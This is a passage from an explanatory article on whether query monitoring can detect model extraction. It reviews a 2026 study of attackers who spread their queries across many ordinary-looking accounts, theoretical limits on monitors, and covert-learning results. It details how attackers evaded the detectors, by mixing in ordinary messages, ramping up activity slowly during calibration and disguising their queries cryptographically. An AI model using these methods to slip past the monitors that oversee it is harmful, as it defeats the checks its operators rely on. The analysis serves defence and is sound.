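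This doesn't show that FDINet could catch an attack carefully divided among accounts. Each simulated client sent 50,000 queries, enough to copy many classifiers from one account. FDINet first discarded any client that didn't look suspicious on its own. As written, the accuracy formula covers only pairs of colluding accounts, so it doesn't measure how often the test would link two honest clients. The test also had trouble distinguishing different attacks that used the same photographs, so it might link two strangers who had downloaded the same public collection.

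### Fifty accounts that look ordinary

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (October 2026), Snigdha Khilar studied the harder problem, in which no account does anything unusual by itself. The study used chatbot conversations rather than images, but its honest traffic came from real users, which makes it much more realistic than the image experiments in that respect.

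The conversations came from WildChat, and Khilar treated each internet address as an account. In each test, Khilar replaced 50 of a week's accounts with attackers trying to copy the chatbot's skills. Together, the attackers sent about 1,640 queries a week, and each sent as many as a typical user. Khilar developed the detectors on earlier weeks, then froze their design and ran them once on 17 later weeks.

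The detectors look for groups of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way. They describe each account by a list of numbers recording how its topics differ from those of the past month. If one account's list is (4, 3) and another's is (2, 1.5), the second account is half as unusual but differs in the same direction. A group of accounts whose lists point in nearly the same direction is suspicious even if no single list is extreme.

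The three main group detectors caught plain attacks, which took their questions straight from a public set of maths problems, in 86% to 100% of the 17 weeks, and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without an attack. In the earlier weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught the same attack at most 1% of the time.

The results were much worse when the attackers tried to hide. When half of each account's queries were ordinary messages, two of the three detectors caught nothing. The third uses only the direction of each list, which the ordinary messages hardly change, and it still caught the attack in 50% to 57% of weeks. In another test on larger weekly populations, it caught 96%.

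Attackers who increased their activity slowly during the calibration period reduced detection even more, because the detectors learned to treat that activity as normal. The detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for the best detector and to 2% or less for the others.

The attackers were also unusually easy to find, since they made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the main tests. When they made up 2.5% of accounts or less, no detector both caught them reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05%.

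To measure what the attackers had gained, Khilar then trained a small language model on the answers. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Training on the answers to 3,000 queries from the plain attack raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best attack that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, 42% as much. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one small model and one test, on which 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400.

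### What carries over to images

The method could work on images if an image encoder replaced the text encoder, although nobody appears to have tried it. Small groups would probably still be hard to detect, because some honest accounts will look alike by chance or habit, and the detector has to find the attackers among them.

The 42% figure probably doesn't carry over. Khilar's attackers had trouble finding messages that were both useful and ordinary, since only about 1.5% of normal messages involved the kind of maths they wanted. If a share s of normal queries is useful, the number of extra useful queries that an attacker can hide among n queries is roughly

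√( 2s(1 − s) n ln(1/a) ),

where a is the false alarm rate. For twelve weeks of 1,640 queries, with s = 1.48% and a = 1%, this gives 51. The attacker would get another 291 or so without exceeding the normal share, which is still a poor return from almost 20,000 queries.

The queries that help someone copy an image classifier are ordinary ones. Someone copying a bird classifier wants answers about photographs of birds, as do its other users. With s close to 1, the attacker doesn't need to add anything unusual. Staying hidden may therefore be much easier on an image service than it was on the chatbot, at least for an attacker with suitable photographs.

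In one of Khilar's more encouraging results, the method started from 30% of the attackers' accounts, which an owner might find through a payment or network check, and identified 96% to 100% of all the attackers. This test used thresholds chosen with knowledge of the correct answers and assumed the size of the group was known, so a real search would do worse.

### When honest groups behave like attackers

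A monitor that looks only at queries cannot distinguish some attacks from honest use. Suppose that in a share p of weeks, a group of honest accounts sends queries in exactly the pattern the attackers would use, and that this group is independent of the rest of the week's traffic. Let d be the chance that the monitor raises an alarm when the attackers are present.

The monitor can't tell the two groups apart, so it also raises an alarm with probability d in each week that has the honest group. False alarms therefore occur in at least a share p × d of honest weeks. If the owner allows false alarms in no more than a share a of weeks, then

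p × d ≤ a, so d ≤ a/p.

With a = 1% and p = 20%, the monitor can catch at most 5% of attacks. More computing power or a better test can't raise this limit.

| Weeks with a similar honest group | Most attacks caught, false alarms in 1% of weeks | Most attacks caught, false alarms in 5% of weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No limit | No limit |
| 5% | 20% | No limit |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 100% | 1% | 5% |

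The same reasoning applies to single accounts. If 1% of honest clients send a service the same public photographs an attacker would use, perhaps to compare the service with competitors, and the owner allows a false alarm rate of 0.1% per client, the monitor can catch at most 10% of attackers who use those photographs.

The bound depends on the two groups being alike. Khilar argues that they are most likely to be alike when an attacker resells access to a model and forwards real customers' requests. Anthropic reported such an operation in 2026, in which 5,380 accounts forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or about six per account per day.

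An image service could face the same problem. A phone app might send its users' plant photographs to a classifier and show them the answers. If the developer also saves the answers and trains a copy on them, the queries don't change. Honest apps of this kind may be active every week, as in the last row of the table.

If the attackers' behaviour differs even slightly from that of honest groups, a patient owner can do better. Evidence adds up from week to week, and the best possible test needs on average about

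ln(1/a) / D

weeks, where D measures how different a week with the attack looks from one without it. Halving the difference D doubles the wait. But an attacker who needs only 10,000 answers may finish before there is enough evidence.

Khilar also tested having the owner slow down a suspected group at randomly chosen times and check whether its work moves to other accounts, which gives evidence that the queries alone can't provide. In simulations, this caught every attacker who moved the work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The test would take about three months.

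### Queries that only look random

The last bound concerns honest clients who happen to behave like attackers. Cryptography gives some attackers a way to make themselves look like honest clients. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies someone who wants to learn a hidden function by querying it at chosen inputs while an untrusted party watches the queries and answers. The watcher should learn nothing about the function or what the learner is looking for, and should have little power to mislead the learner by changing the answers.

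Canetti and Karchmer had outsourced research in mind, where, for example, a drug company pays a laboratory to run experiments but doesn't want to reveal what it hopes to find. A monitor sees a client's queries much as the laboratory sees the company's experiments, and Canetti and Karchmer point out that their work exposes limits in existing defences against model extraction.

The attacker sends queries that look random to anyone without a secret key, then uses the key to interpret the answers. A well-encrypted message similarly looks random to anyone who can't decrypt it. As with encryption, the disguise works only if some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

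For the main result about monitors, that problem is learning parity with noise (LPN). The secret is a string of bits, such as 1011. Someone picks a random string, such as 1101, and counts the positions where both strings have a 1. The answer is 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. Here the count is two, so the answer is 0. With enough random strings and their answers, anyone can work out the secret by ordinary algebra. But if a small share of the answers are wrong, and nobody knows which, finding the secret seems to become extremely hard for long strings.

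Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, applied this to defences that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Karchmer calls such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from reverse-engineering the model. He proved that, for models that a reasonably small decision tree can compute, no efficient defence of this type can be sound and satisfy even a basic form of completeness, unless LPN is easier than cryptographers believe.

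A complete defence has to accept honest clients, so it also has to accept queries that no efficient program can distinguish from theirs. The attacker sends such queries. If the defence could detect them, it would be an efficient program for telling disguised queries from honest ones, and someone could use it to attack LPN.

Each assumption limits what this means for a real image classifier:

- The theorem covers small decision trees. A neural network can imitate such a tree, so no monitor of this kind can be provably safe for every possible network. But this doesn't imply that a covert attack exists for a particular classifier of birds or traffic signs.
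- The disguised queries have to resemble what honest clients send. Random-looking strings of bits may pass as normal for some kinds of data. As images they would look like noise, and the commercial face services that Liang and colleagues tested rejected noise.
- "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. An attack can meet that definition and still need far more queries than anyone could afford.
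- The theorem is about defences that only observe. It doesn't cover a service that gives everyone less informative answers.

There seems to be no published covert attack on an image classifier, so queries that use ordinary photographs are a greater threat to an owner than queries that use disguised noise. For now, the theorem is mainly a reason to doubt any vendor who claims its monitor is guaranteed to protect every model.

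The need for a hard problem like LPN may also depend on having a single watcher. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), which studies learning from quantum data, describes earlier work in which the learner divides its questions among several servers and doesn't need to assume that any such problem is hard. If an owner licenses the same classifier to several hosting companies, comparing their logs would be sensible, although nobody has shown that an attacker could exploit the separation in practice.

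In Karchmer's framework, a complete and sound monitor forces attackers to query the model as honest clients do. Observing queries is then enough to protect the model if learning it from honest queries is hard. For many image classifiers this isn't hard, since researchers have trained close copies using only ordinary photographs and the labels the classifiers returned.
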